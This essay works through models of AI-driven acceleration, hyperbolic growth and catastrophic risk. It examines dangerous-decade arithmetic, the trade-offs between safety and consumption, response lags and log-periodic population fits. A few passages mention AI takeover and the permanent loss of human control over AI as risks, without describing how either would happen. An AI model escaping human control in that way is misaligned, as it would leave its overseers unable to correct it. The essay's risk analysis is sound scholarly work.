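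Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher on the index. But these figures come from informal polls and interviews. If research effort had risen 12-fold, we would expect progress to be more than twice as fast, unless extra effort adds very little.

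Unreleased models account for part of the difference between METR's result and the steady public index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could show one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. But the internal models continue to run ahead of the old trend, which fits a single change of pace better than a single jump. Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5 in September to about 1.7, before METR estimated 1.9. The rising estimates could mean that progress is still accelerating, or that researchers are measuring one change more accurately as new models come out.

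Even if AI caused all of the increase, a lasting pace of 1.9 times the old one would correspond to a feedback loop a little less than half as strong as a singularity requires. But the loop may be getting stronger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi says several forecasters have brought their dates forward since METR's reports, and wonders whether they should be so sensitive to a few points on one graph.

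Naam hasn't changed his mind. In November he argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research task OpenAI's models can handle grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, while METR's comes from Anthropic, so differences between the companies may explain the discrepancy. AI may also be speeding up research by helping people with many short tasks long before it can do a long one alone. If so, the pace of progress is a better test of a hyperbola than task length. For growth to be hyperbolic, that pace would have to keep rising well past a doubling. The safety pauses of 2026 will make the next few measurements harder to interpret.

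## Why might catastrophes bunch together before the singularity?

Catastrophes would bunch together if technology kept putting more dangerous tools into more people's hands, because the hazard rate would keep rising. Shovelain and Turchin make the fullest case for this. They conclude that the accumulated risk of a global catastrophe will go from negligible to overwhelming within one "dangerous decade", which could start as early as the 2020s. Correcting two slips in their arithmetic delays the danger by more than ten years, but the risk still climbs steeply. Their assumption of exponential growth is a bigger problem for the claim that catastrophes would cluster before the singularity. If growth is hyperbolic, the chance of reaching any given level of technology is much better, even with the same link between technology and danger.

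### More agents with more dangerous tools

Shovelain and Turchin use "agent" for anyone with access to a dangerous technology, such as a laboratory, a state or a single person. They ignore agents' motives and assume that each agent has a small chance per year of causing a catastrophe, whether by accident or by deliberately trying to kill everybody. They worry most about "rational risk-taking", in which an agent takes a risk to gain an advantage and underestimates the side effects.

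Their example is the first nuclear test. They say physicists carried it out despite some estimated chance of igniting the atmosphere, because the physicists expected the Soviet Union to run the same experiment eventually. The example is weak, since the physicists had already calculated that ignition was all but impossible. But the incentive is real, because an agent who forgoes a risky experiment may lose to a rival who runs it.

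In this account, the hazard rate rises because more agents can afford the technology as prices fall, each tool can do more harm, and new kinds of danger appear. The paper applies this mainly to biotechnology and AI. Amateurs can already buy kits for modifying genes, and the price of reading DNA has fallen faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. However, making a dangerous virus requires more than reading DNA, so the price of reading DNA is a poor guide to how many people could make one.

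According to the paper, enrolment in machine learning courses had been growing about tenfold a year since 2015. At that rate, enrolment of 10,000 would exceed the world's population within six years, so the growth had to slow quickly. And most people who take a course couldn't build a self-improving machine.

Shovelain and Turchin expect amateur biologists to follow the path of computer hackers, who began by experimenting and later wrote viruses for money or revenge. The number of new computer viruses rose from one a year to about a thousand during the 1980s, and by the 2010s there were a million new malicious programs a day. This growth shows how fast a harmful technology can spread, but it also counts against the model, because new malicious programs became hundreds of millions of times more frequent without causing a global catastrophe. If each one had kept the same chance of doing lasting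 damage, computer networks would have become unusable long ago. The hazard rate depends on the number of agents multiplied by the danger each one poses, and that danger can fall as the number of agents grows.

### Correcting the model

In the simplest case, n agents each have a chance p per year of causing a catastrophe, and neither number changes. The chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is:

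P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

According to Shovelain and Turchin, Sotos used the same equation in *Biotechnology and the Lifetime of Technical Civilizations* (2017) to explain why we see no sign of civilisations on other planets. If biotechnology gives enough agents the means to destroy a civilisation, that civilisation may not last long enough for others to notice it. Sotos calculated median lifetimes of hundreds of years or more, such as 693 years for 100 agents who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of destroying their civilisation. His hazard rate is constant, so catastrophes in his model don't become more frequent over time or make one another more likely, and any clusters would be due to chance.

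Shovelain and Turchin object that a technological civilisation can't stand still, because it will run short of resources if it stops developing new technology. They therefore let the number of agents grow exponentially from a starting number a:

n(t) = a·e^(kt)

If the number of agents doubles every two years, the median lifetime in the example drops from 693 years to 16.

The number of agents is now different every year, so each year has its own chance of passing safely. Multiplying these chances together gives the chance of surviving the whole period. The result depends on the total number of agent-years, where one agent-year is one agent having access for one year:

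P = 1 − (1 − p)^[a(e^(kT) − 1)/k]

The draft contains an equation that correctly multiplies the years together, followed by an author's query about why the product sign is there. But the plotted curve leaves the product out. It multiplies the number of agents in year T by T, as if everyone with access in year T had had it from the beginning. By year 20, this counts ten times too many agent-years. The number of agents is also meant to double every two years, but the draft sets k at 0.5, which makes it double every 1.4 years.

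The table shows the accumulated risk of a catastrophe with and without these slips. Both the table and the plotted curve start with one agent and a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per year.

| Year | As plotted | Correct sum, doubling every 1.4 years | Correct sum, doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 24% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 99% | 36% | 3% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 99.5% | 15% |
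| 30 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 61% |
| 35 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99.5% |

Correcting the sum lowers the risk at year 20 from 99% to 36%, and correcting the doubling time as well lowers it to 3%. With both corrections, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not in year 29 instead of year 17.

Shovelain and Turchin describe the growth in risk as "at least double exponential". In this version of the model, only the chance of survival changes at that pace, as it collapses near the end. The hazard rate grows exponentially, and so does the accumulated risk while it is still small. In a note on the draft's later online version, Turchin says that work on it stopped in 2018 but that the idea of "hyper-exponential" growth in accumulated risk still holds. For accumulated risk to grow that fast, each agent's chance of causing a catastrophe would also have to rise extremely quickly. Turchin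 now thinks that AI and warfare with billions of drones are much more serious than the other risks.

### How long is the dangerous decade?

After the corrections, the risk of catastrophe still rises from 5% to 95% in about six doublings of the number of agents, whatever the starting risk. The chance of survival is e^(−H), where H is the hazard rate added up over time. A 5% risk corresponds to an H of 0.051 and a 95% risk to an H of 3.0, which is 58 times as large. Since H doubles about as fast as the number of agents, a 58-fold increase takes about 5.9 doublings, or about 12 years if each doubling takes two years.

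Making every agent ten times less dangerous delays this rise in risk by 3.3 doublings, or six to seven years, but doesn't slow it. Under a constant hazard rate, by contrast, cumulative risk takes 58 times as long to reach 95% as to reach 5%, so no decade stands out as especially dangerous.

Shovelain and Turchin point out that human ageing follows a similar curve. An adult's chance of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If six doublings separate the age by which 5% of a generation has died from the age by which 95% has, the gap should be a little under 50 years, which is about right for rich countries. The comparison is a useful check on the mathematics, but it can't show that dangerous technologies behave like ageing bodies.

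The length of the dangerous period depends on how quickly the number of agents doubles, and the paper offers little direct evidence for a doubling time of two years. It also considers a faster rate. Because wealth is unequal, halving the price of equipment may triple the number of people who can afford it. If the price halved every two years, the number of agents would double every 1.3 years and the climb would take about seven years. But this calculation uses a figure for how wealth is spread among the very rich, which may not apply to buyers of cheap laboratory equipment.

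Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly, as the authors accept. The number of states with them rose from one in 1945 to nine by 2006, doubling about every 19 years. At that rate, going from 5% to 95% adoption would take more than a century.

The number of agents can't grow forever either, and the climb takes six doublings whatever the starting risk only if that number can keep doubling until the climb ends. With a doubling time of two years, the hazard rate has to reach about one catastrophe per year to finish the climb in six doublings. In a world of 8 billion people, each person would need, on average, at least about a 1 in 8 billion chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If the average chance is lower than that, the risk would still build up slowly even if everyone had the technology.

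Shovelain and Turchin get an even shorter climb by letting p rise as well:

p(t) = b·e^(c·e^(dt))

Here b, c and d are constants. The reasoning is that a growing number of researchers shortens the technological distance to a catastrophe exponentially, and that the chance of causing one rises exponentially as this distance shrinks. In the draft's example, an agent's chance of causing a catastrophe rises from about 1 in 6,000 to certainty in less than three years, after which the formula gives probabilities above 100%. The draft contains a query about how to prevent this, but gives no justification for such a steep rise.

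A milder assumption is that p doubles every two years, as the number of agents does. The hazard rate would then double every year, and the climb would take about six years.

The number of kinds of danger could also grow. The paper counts about ten main types of existential risk, compared with one at the start of the nuclear age, and assumes that the number is growing exponentially. If it rose from one to ten between 1945 and 2018, it doubled only about every 22 years. The count has the same weakness as the lists of milestones in evolution and technology, because people divide recent dangers more finely than older ones. Some of the increase must come from people thinking harder about risk.

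The draft leaves open whether to combine the risks by adding their probabilities, which works only when the probabilities are small. Four independent risks of 30% each would add up to 120%, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. Hazard rates, however, can be added, so a new type of danger always raises the total.

The calendar dates in the paper are only illustrations. If year 10 of the plotted curve is 2020, the risk reaches 37% in 2026. Even on this curve, which exaggerates the risk, it is more likely that no catastrophe happens by then, so the absence of one would be only weak evidence against the argument.

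### Would smaller catastrophes come first?

Shovelain and Turchin argue that smaller catastrophes will probably come before larger ones and may stop technological growth before human extinction becomes possible, which would limit global risk. They don't give an equation for this, but they cite an estimate by the writer Willard Wells that smaller catastrophes are two or three times as probable as larger ones.

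If smaller catastrophes are two or three times as probable as larger ones every year, the first catastrophe has a 67% to 75% chance of being a smaller one, which leaves a substantial chance that a larger one comes first. The warning time would also be short, because if the hazard rate doubles every two years, the risk of larger catastrophes is only two or three years behind the risk of smaller ones.

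Stopping technological growth also wouldn't make the world safe in this model. The agents would keep the tools they already had, so the hazard rate would stay at the level it had reached. By the time there is a 50% chance that a smaller catastrophe has happened, the hazard rate for larger ones is 8% to 12% a year. If growth stopped then, a larger catastrophe would follow after about ten years on average.

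For the smaller catastrophe to prevent the larger one, it would also have to take dangerous tools away from agents, for example by destroying laboratories and supply chains. The paper suggests that countries could also respond to a smaller catastrophe by handing power to a global body that prevents further ones. Either effect would make later catastrophes less likely, which is the opposite of contagion.

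### Simultaneous pandemics and chains of disasters

If the number of agents grows fast enough, several smaller catastrophes could happen at once and together do as much damage as a large one. Turchin, Green and Denkenberger proposed this in 2017 in *Multiple Simultaneous Pandemics as Most Dangerous Global Catastrophic Risk Connected with Bioweapons and Synthetic Biology*. In Shovelain and Turchin's summary, many agents release viruses at about the same time, though no single virus would cause a global catastrophe alone.

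In this argument, the agents act independently, and the releases bunch together only because so many people have gained the ability at once. The diseases might still make one another worse, for example by filling the same hospitals, but they might also limit one another. The paper cites work by David Manheim on how social distancing and the deaths of people who spread a disease widely can restrict a pandemic. Distancing against one virus would often slow the others too.

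Simultaneous pandemics would require the number of agents to grow much faster than in the model, where it doubles every two years, unless something else coordinates the releases, such as a war or a published recipe. Suppose that a first release has become as likely as not, and that the world needs six months to react before it can prevent further releases. At the model's growth rate, the expected number of further releases in those six months is only 0.13. For two to be expected, the number of agents would have to double every three months.

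Other writers have studied contagion. In 2013, for example, Seth Baum and two colleagues described a "double catastrophe" in which people cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and society then collapses for another reason. Nobody would replace the particles, and temperatures would rise quickly just as people were least able to cope. A chain like this requires only one initial disaster and a society that depends on continual maintenance, so it gives no special reason to expect a cluster just before a singularity.

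### What changes under hyperbolic growth

Shovelain and Turchin say that doubling times have been getting shorter, from three years for electronics at the beginning of the twentieth century to three and a half months for the computing power used for neural networks by 2018. But they don't work out how continued acceleration would affect the risk. The calculation below does this by extending their approach to cover hyperbolic growth.

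Let y be the level of technology, and suppose that the hazard rate is:

hazard rate = c·y^m

The constant c sets the overall level of danger, and m measures how strongly danger rises with technology. If m is zero, the hazard rate does not depend on technology, and if m is 1, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate.

On a hyperbola with B = 1, each doubling of technology takes half as long as the one before. From one doubling to the next, the hazard rate therefore rises by a factor of 2^m, but people are exposed to it for half as long. The accumulated hazard per doubling changes by this factor:

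2^m × 1/2 = 2^(m−1)

If m is 1 or more, each doubling is at least as dangerous as the last, so the accumulated hazard grows without limit over infinitely many doublings and the probability of surviving to the singularity date is zero. If m is below 1, each doubling is safer than the last and the accumulated hazard is finite, so survival to the singularity date is possible.

For other values of B the factor is 2^(m−B), so the dividing line is m = B. Roodman estimates that B is 0.55 for world output, in which case survival is impossible if m is 0.55 or more. When B is smaller, growth is slower and technology stays longer at each level, so a weaker link between technology and danger is enough to make a catastrophe certain before t*.

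A technological singularity requires only a finite level of technology. If reaching that level takes n doublings, the chance of surviving them can be high even when the chance of surviving to t* is zero. The table uses B = 1 and a 2% risk for the first doubling. The 2% is only an example, since nobody has measured the real figure.

| m | Survival after 10 doublings | Survival after 20 doublings | Survival to t* |
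|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| 1 | 82% | 67% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 22% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 2 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |

The number of doublings needed is as uncertain as the risk. In Kendiukhov's illustration, people start 100 times more able than machines, so machines catch up after fewer than seven doublings. At a 2% risk per doubling, the chance of reaching that point without a catastrophe is about 87%.

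Survival looks much less likely under exponential growth. If y stands for the number of agents, Shovelain and Turchin's main model has m = 1 and exponential growth. Each doubling of y takes the same amount of time, but the hazard rate doubles, so the hazard accumulated per doubling also doubles. Starting from the same 2% risk, the chance of survival is 53% after five doublings and about one in a billion after ten. With the same m, hyperbolic growth leaves an 82% chance after ten doublings because it passes through the dangerous levels much faster.

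Faster acceleration means more catastrophes per year, but not necessarily more per doubling of technology or more in total before the singularity. With m = 1 and a 2% risk per doubling, the hazard rate is about 0.03% a year with 100 years left, 0.3% with ten years left, 3% with one year left and 30% with five weeks left. Catastrophes would clearly bunch together, yet there would be only one every 50 doublings on average, and most worlds would reach the singularity after ten or 20 doublings without having had any.

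A cluster therefore requires both a rising hazard rate and a high risk per doubling. Even if catastrophes didn't interrupt growth, the risk per doubling would have to be about 14% to produce an average of three catastrophes in 20 doublings. At that risk, the chance of getting through all 20 without a catastrophe would be 5%.

The last few doublings before t* also happen too fast for many kinds of disaster to unfold. A pandemic takes months to spread around the world, so a hazard rate calculated for the final five weeks means little for pandemics.

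### Dangerous inventions and slow adaptation

The calculation so far has tied danger to the level of technology, but danger may instead come from new inventions. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. In Shovelain and Turchin's summary, a catastrophe is a "black ball" that an unlucky civilisation draws through an unexpected technological development.

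Suppose that each doubling of technology brings the same number of inventions, and each invention has the same small chance of being a black ball. The risk per doubling is then constant, as it is when m and B are equal. Under hyperbolic growth, inventions come ever faster, so the chance per year of drawing a black ball rises as t* approaches. This supports bunching in the sense of a rising hazard rate. However, a single black ball may be enough to end the process, so the hypothesis doesn't predict a series of catastrophes or a smaller catastrophe that gives warning first.

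The two accounts also imply different effects from a pause in technological growth. A pause would not change the hazard rate if the danger comes from agents who already have the tools, but if it comes from inventing new technologies, a pause would remove it, except for any danger from existing inventions.

David Manheim suggested in *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018) that an accumulation of "grey balls" might cause an existential catastrophe without any black ball. If each grey ball just adds some danger, the hazard rate rises and catastrophes bunch together. But if each one damages society's ability to withstand the next, the result is contagion, which fits the word "fragility" in the title better.

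Danger may also depend on how far technology has outpaced people's ability to handle it. In *Preparing for the 21st Century Existential Risks*, LePoire writes that technology seems to be accelerating while the social response to its benefits and side effects lags. He adds that this has led many thinkers, including the astronomer Martin Rees, to question whether humans can survive it.

Suppose society takes 20 years to learn to handle any level of technology. If technology grows exponentially at 1% a year, it is always about 1.2 times as advanced as the level society can handle. On a hyperbola with B = 1, the ratio is also 1.2 when 100 years are left before t*, but it rises to 2 with 20 years left and 21 with one year left.

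This is the best reason to think that hyperbolic growth would be especially dangerous. But if the hazard rate is proportional to the ratio, the shorter doubling times cancel the rise in the hazard rate, and the risk per doubling settles at a constant level as t* approaches. Later doublings would become more and more dangerous only if the hazard rate rose faster than the ratio.

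## Can safety keep pace with accelerating technology?

Safety can keep pace with technology as long as people have time to respond to each new danger, but if growth is hyperbolic, safety could fall far behind in the last few years before the singularity. The main objection to the argument that catastrophes would cluster then is that danger doesn't have to rise with technology. Some inventions protect people, and richer societies can afford more protection. Shovelain and Turchin's model doesn't include these safety improvements, so its hazard rate can only go up.

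### Why richer societies buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a society that decides how much consumption to give up for safety. They count only extinction and equally complete and permanent losses of welfare as catastrophes. Their hazard rate is:

hazard rate = d·A^α·x^β

A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety. The share they actually consume is x, so a lower x means more safety. People can give up consumption by paying for pandemic detection or by banning a profitable but risky product. The constant d scales the overall danger, α measures how strongly technology raises it, and β measures how strongly safety effort lowers it.

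In the main illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard rate if x stays the same, while halving x cuts the hazard rate to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology and halves x to keep consumption constant therefore halves its hazard rate. Keeping consumption constant as technology grows lowers the hazard rate whenever β is greater than α.

A poor society won't make that choice, because its people need the extra consumption too much. They leave x at 1, and the hazard rate rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. Eventually safety becomes worth the lost consumption, and the hazard rate starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

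Whether risk falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and wellbeing has an upper limit. In that case, the hazard rate eventually falls in proportion to A^(−q), where:

q = (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

When γ is 1.5, q is 0.2, and each doubling of technology lowers the hazard rate by 13%. Safety spending has changed the exponent m, which measures how strongly danger rises with technology, from 1 to −0.2. Hyperbolic growth would then make each doubling much safer than the one before.

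Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this society from 1949, with technology growing at 2% a year. In the simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today, peaks around 2049 and then falls. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. More than 90% of the remaining risk comes after the peak, because the hazard rate eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the danger parameters partly to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% and the 2049 peak are not forecasts.

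If γ is 1 or less, the hazard rate falls too slowly or levels off above zero, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. If β is no greater than α, people can't become safer without cutting their consumption towards zero.

According to a summary of his argument, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the danger in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model comes from consumption, when new technology is a more plausible cause of the worst risks. The 2024 model partly addresses this objection by letting technology raise the hazard rate directly. But it still assumes that a society willing to give up enough consumption can make any technology safe.

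### Does faster growth shorten the dangerous period?

If danger depends on the level of technology, faster growth lowers total risk by reducing the time spent at each level, as in the comparison of hyperbolic and exponential growth.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of survival from 65% to 65.7%. The gain is small because the jump removes only ten years of risk. Stopping growth permanently is much worse, because the hazard rate then never falls and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

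Danger may instead come from developing new technologies. Faster growth then raises the total risk only if running risky experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another. A good safety policy makes such an increase less likely in the 2024 model, but mainly because the model assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. That assumption is realistic for monitoring sewage for viruses, but not for equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

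The newer version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) makes the more limited claim that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". This rate can be finite because faster growth reduces one kind of risk and can increase the other, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. The newsletter's own conclusion that risk "is outrun" ignores this limit. On a hyperbola, the growth rate passes every finite value before t*, so it would eventually pass a finite safest rate too.

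### How much risk would people accept?

Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In his main example, the AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. The society should keep using it as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is currently worth about six times a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, and γ determines how fast.

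| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times as high | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, the society never uses the AI in any of these cases. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the important result is how much the answer depends on γ.

A singularity makes little difference here when wellbeing has an upper limit. With Jones's figures and γ at 2, even infinite consumption would raise wellbeing by only a sixth, so it would be worth a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven. Jones makes an exception for AI that also helps people live longer, because longer lives can directly offset the lives at risk.

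Jones therefore supports Trammell and Aschenbrenner's view that rich people should be cautious. If γ is 2 or more, the society in his model would stop using the AI long before danger built up. But in both models one decision-maker weighs the benefits and risks for everyone, while real companies and countries compete. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a large enough market race to build human-level AI even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

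In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh gives further reasons to expect too little safety. Future generations can't vote or pay for their own protection, and each country can leave the expense to others. He cites a later calculation by Jones that spending more than 8% of GDP on reducing AI risk could be justified even if people cared only about themselves.

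Actual spending seems to be far lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. They think this is probably a great underestimate, because it leaves out income lost to regulation and spending that also serves other purposes. But even a figure a thousand times higher would be less than 0.2% of output.

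### When safety takes five years

Even a society willing to make sacrifices for safety may get it too late. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner can adjust x at once, but laws, treaties and vaccines take time to produce. The first nuclear explosion was in 1945, and governments didn't sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968. Leigh similarly warns of extinction threats that develop too quickly for institutions to respond.

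Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the danger with an example in which safety improves on a fixed schedule. The hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology, so it falls over time unless technology grows too fast. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk is finite and survival is possible. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain, because safety didn't speed up along with technology.

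In the next example, a society's protection again lags behind its technology, but by five years instead of 20. Technology follows a hyperbola with B = 1, starting 40 years before t*. The hazard rate would be 0.1% a year if protection were fully up to date. The table shows the risk during each doubling if the hazard rate is proportional to the ratio of technology to protection, and if it is proportional to the square of that ratio.

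| Doubling | Time it takes | Ratio of technology to protection at the start | Risk, proportional to ratio | Risk, proportional to ratio squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 years | 1.13 | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 2nd | 10 years | 1.25 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 3rd | 5 years | 1.5 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 4th | 2.5 years | 2 | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 5th | 15 months | 3 | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| 6th | 7.5 months | 5 | 0.4% | 2.7% |
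| 8th | about 8 weeks | 17 | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| 10th | about 2 weeks | 65 | 0.3% | 28% |

From the fourth doubling onwards, technology doubles in less time than it takes to respond. In the proportional case this hardly matters, because each doubling is so short. The chance of surviving ten doublings is 93%, compared with 79% if every doubling took 20 years. In the squared case, the risk stops falling once a doubling takes about as long as a response, and then climbs steeply. The chance of surviving ten doublings is 47%, compared with 75% with steady 20-year doublings. The squared case could be realistic if new tools are both more harmful and available to more people.

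Response times can also shrink. People were receiving COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, much sooner than in the example. If response times halved whenever doubling times did, technology would never get further ahead of protection. But a treaty takes as long as its slowest important member takes to agree, and better technology may do little to speed that up.

### A century of challenges in a decade

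In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Forethought's summary of the paper says that the amount of thinking AI can do is growing more than twentyfold a year. The paper's conclusion doesn't depend on AI improving its own software or on companies continuing to add computing power, but it does require AI to first become able to take over a meaningful share of researchers' work.

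If technology advanced at ten times its present pace, it would change as much during the five years it took to pass a law as it now does in 50. Had nuclear technology developed ten times as fast, the progress made in the 23 years between the first nuclear explosion and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have taken about two years and four months. Negotiators would have needed to finish the treaty in that time to reach agreement at the same stage of nuclear technology.

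MacAskill and Moorhouse call the problems created by accelerating technology "grand challenges". These include AI takeover, new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, the treatment of digital beings and races for resources in space. Several could do permanent harm without killing many people or stopping technology, so facing many of them within a decade wouldn't necessarily mean a cluster of catastrophes.

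AI could help most where research causes the delay. It might design vaccines, detect new pathogens or find security flaws as quickly as it creates new dangers, although running clinical trials and building factories would still take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse also hope for better collective decision-making, which could shorten political delays.

However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that people can't always leave these challenges to future AI systems. AI takeover is the clearest case, because people would need to know that an AI was trustworthy before relying on it to prevent a takeover. Preventing autocracy is also hard to leave to AI, since whoever controls the best AI may be the person others need protection from.

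### How productive is safety research?

Delay reduces danger only if people use the time to make technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and building better models. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. Gan borrows judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during those months.

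To keep the risk below roughly 1% a month, safety research must make the final model 57 times less dangerous. At the assumed rate of progress, this takes at least 17 months even if the company puts all its computing power into safety. When the company develops at full speed, it gives safety only 5% of that power. In Gan's alternative, the company works only on safety at first, then follows the original development path up to a year late. By then it has more computing power, so it can build the models on the delayed schedule and still do more safety research. This cuts the total risk from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than Gan's central assumption.

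A general slowdown would help much less, because it would leave dangerous models in use for longer without necessarily making them safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument against slowing all technology is therefore compatible with delaying one technology until it is safer.

Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Measuring it would require tracking how often AI systems cause serious harm as their abilities and the research on their safety increase. If each doubling of ability required more safety research than the last, optimists would need to show that safety budgets or productivity were growing fast enough to compensate.

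Response times would be easier to measure. Researchers could list dangerous technologies and record when each became usable and when an effective safeguard arrived. Institutions have kept up so far if this delay has shrunk as fast as technology's doubling time, but not if it has stayed at several years while doubling times fell below that. Researchers would also need to check whether accidents and near misses rise in proportion to the gap between technology and safeguards or faster, because in the five-year example this determines whether acceleration raises or lowers the total risk.

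## Do growth models predict crises near the singularity?

Several growth models predict crises near a singularity date, but the crises come from assumptions that the modellers add to the growth equation. Most of these crises are too mild or too vaguely defined to count as catastrophes. Shovelain and Turchin's model keeps the growth curve smooth and calculates how likely a catastrophe is at each point along it. Other writers make crises part of growth itself. They describe crises as waves on the curve, as moments when a city needs a new idea to keep growing, or as the result of technology advancing faster than people's restraint.

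### Waves that speed up

A log-periodic oscillation is a wave on a growth curve whose peaks come closer together by a constant ratio as the singularity date nears. Suppose the ratio is 2 and the singularity date is 2052. If one peak comes 160 years before that date, in 1892, the next three come 80, 40 and 20 years before it, in 1972, 2012 and 2032. Infinitely many more would follow before 2052. If a crisis came after every peak, the crises would cluster just before the singularity.

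Johansen and Sornette looked for such a wave in world population by adding a cosine to a hyperbola:

N = A + [K + C·cos(ω·ln(t* − t) + φ)]/(t* − t)^z

N is population, and K/(t* − t)^z is the ordinary hyperbola, with z equal to 1/B. C sets the height of the wave, φ shifts it along the curve, and A is a constant that matters mainly in the distant past. The wave speeds up because the logarithm falls by the same amount whenever the time left before t* shrinks by the same factor. Each cycle therefore lasts until the time left has shrunk by a factor of e^(2π/ω).

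The best fit to 18 population estimates from the year 0 to 1998 has a singularity date of 2056, a ratio of 2.7, and a wave about 8% as high as the hyperbola. Johansen and Sornette repeated the fit seven times, adding or removing a few points at either end of the record. They settled on a date of 2052 ± 10 and a ratio of 2.8 ± 0.3.

Johansen and Sornette's reasons for expecting a wave come from physics. A material under strain, for example, suffers bursts of damage separated by quiet spells, in a log-periodic pattern that continues until the material breaks. They argue that such waves should be common near singularities. But they don't derive the wave from anything about births, deaths or inventions, so only the data can support their conjecture that it appears in population growth.

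Growth models do help explain why population and the economy might share a singularity date. Suppose technology grows in proportion to its own level to the power θ times the capital stock to the power β. With capital fixed, a singularity requires θ to be above 1. If better technology also leads to more capital, only θ + β has to be above 1, and technology and capital then go to infinity on the same date.

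The economic data are a poor test of this result. In those equations, output itself follows a hyperbola, but Johansen and Sornette fitted hyperbolas to the logarithm of world output and of six stock market indices, which implies much faster growth near the singularity. For most of these series, they chose singularity dates such as 2040, 2050 and 2060 in advance and found that each fitted reasonably well. The fits themselves produced reliable dates only for two American indices, the Dow Jones and the S&P. Curves without a wave gave 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P, and a curve with a wave gave 2053 for the Dow.

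### Is the wave real?

The formula has seven adjustable numbers, and the population record has at most 19 points. Johansen and Sornette regard only t*, z and ω as key physical variables, because they calculate A, K and C from the others and treat φ as a choice of units. But they choose A, K and C to minimize the error, so these numbers also help the curve fit the points.

Adding the wave cuts the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size, or to about 30% after allowing for the wave's three extra parameters. That would be a large improvement if the errors in the data were independent. But Johansen and Sornette say that population figures for past centuries all come from statistical models, which tend to smooth the record.

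*Artifactual log-periodicity in finite size data* (Huang, Johansen and colleagues, 1999), which Sornette also co-wrote, had already shown that smoothing can turn pure noise into a log-periodic wave. Random noise contains waves of every length, and smoothing the data or adding it up removes the short ones. If the data points are spread evenly in the logarithm of time, the remaining waves are log-periodic. The most common false wave completes about one and a half cycles over the whole record. This effect explained almost all of the log-periodicity the team found in 27 sequences of earthquake aftershocks.

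Population estimates are sparse for ancient times and dense for the twentieth century, which is close to the spacing that produces false waves. The population wave completes about 3.6 cycles, more than the most common false wave, which is some evidence that it is real. But about 1.3 of those cycles fall before 1500, when the record has only three points, and the remaining 2.3 are harder to distinguish from an artefact.

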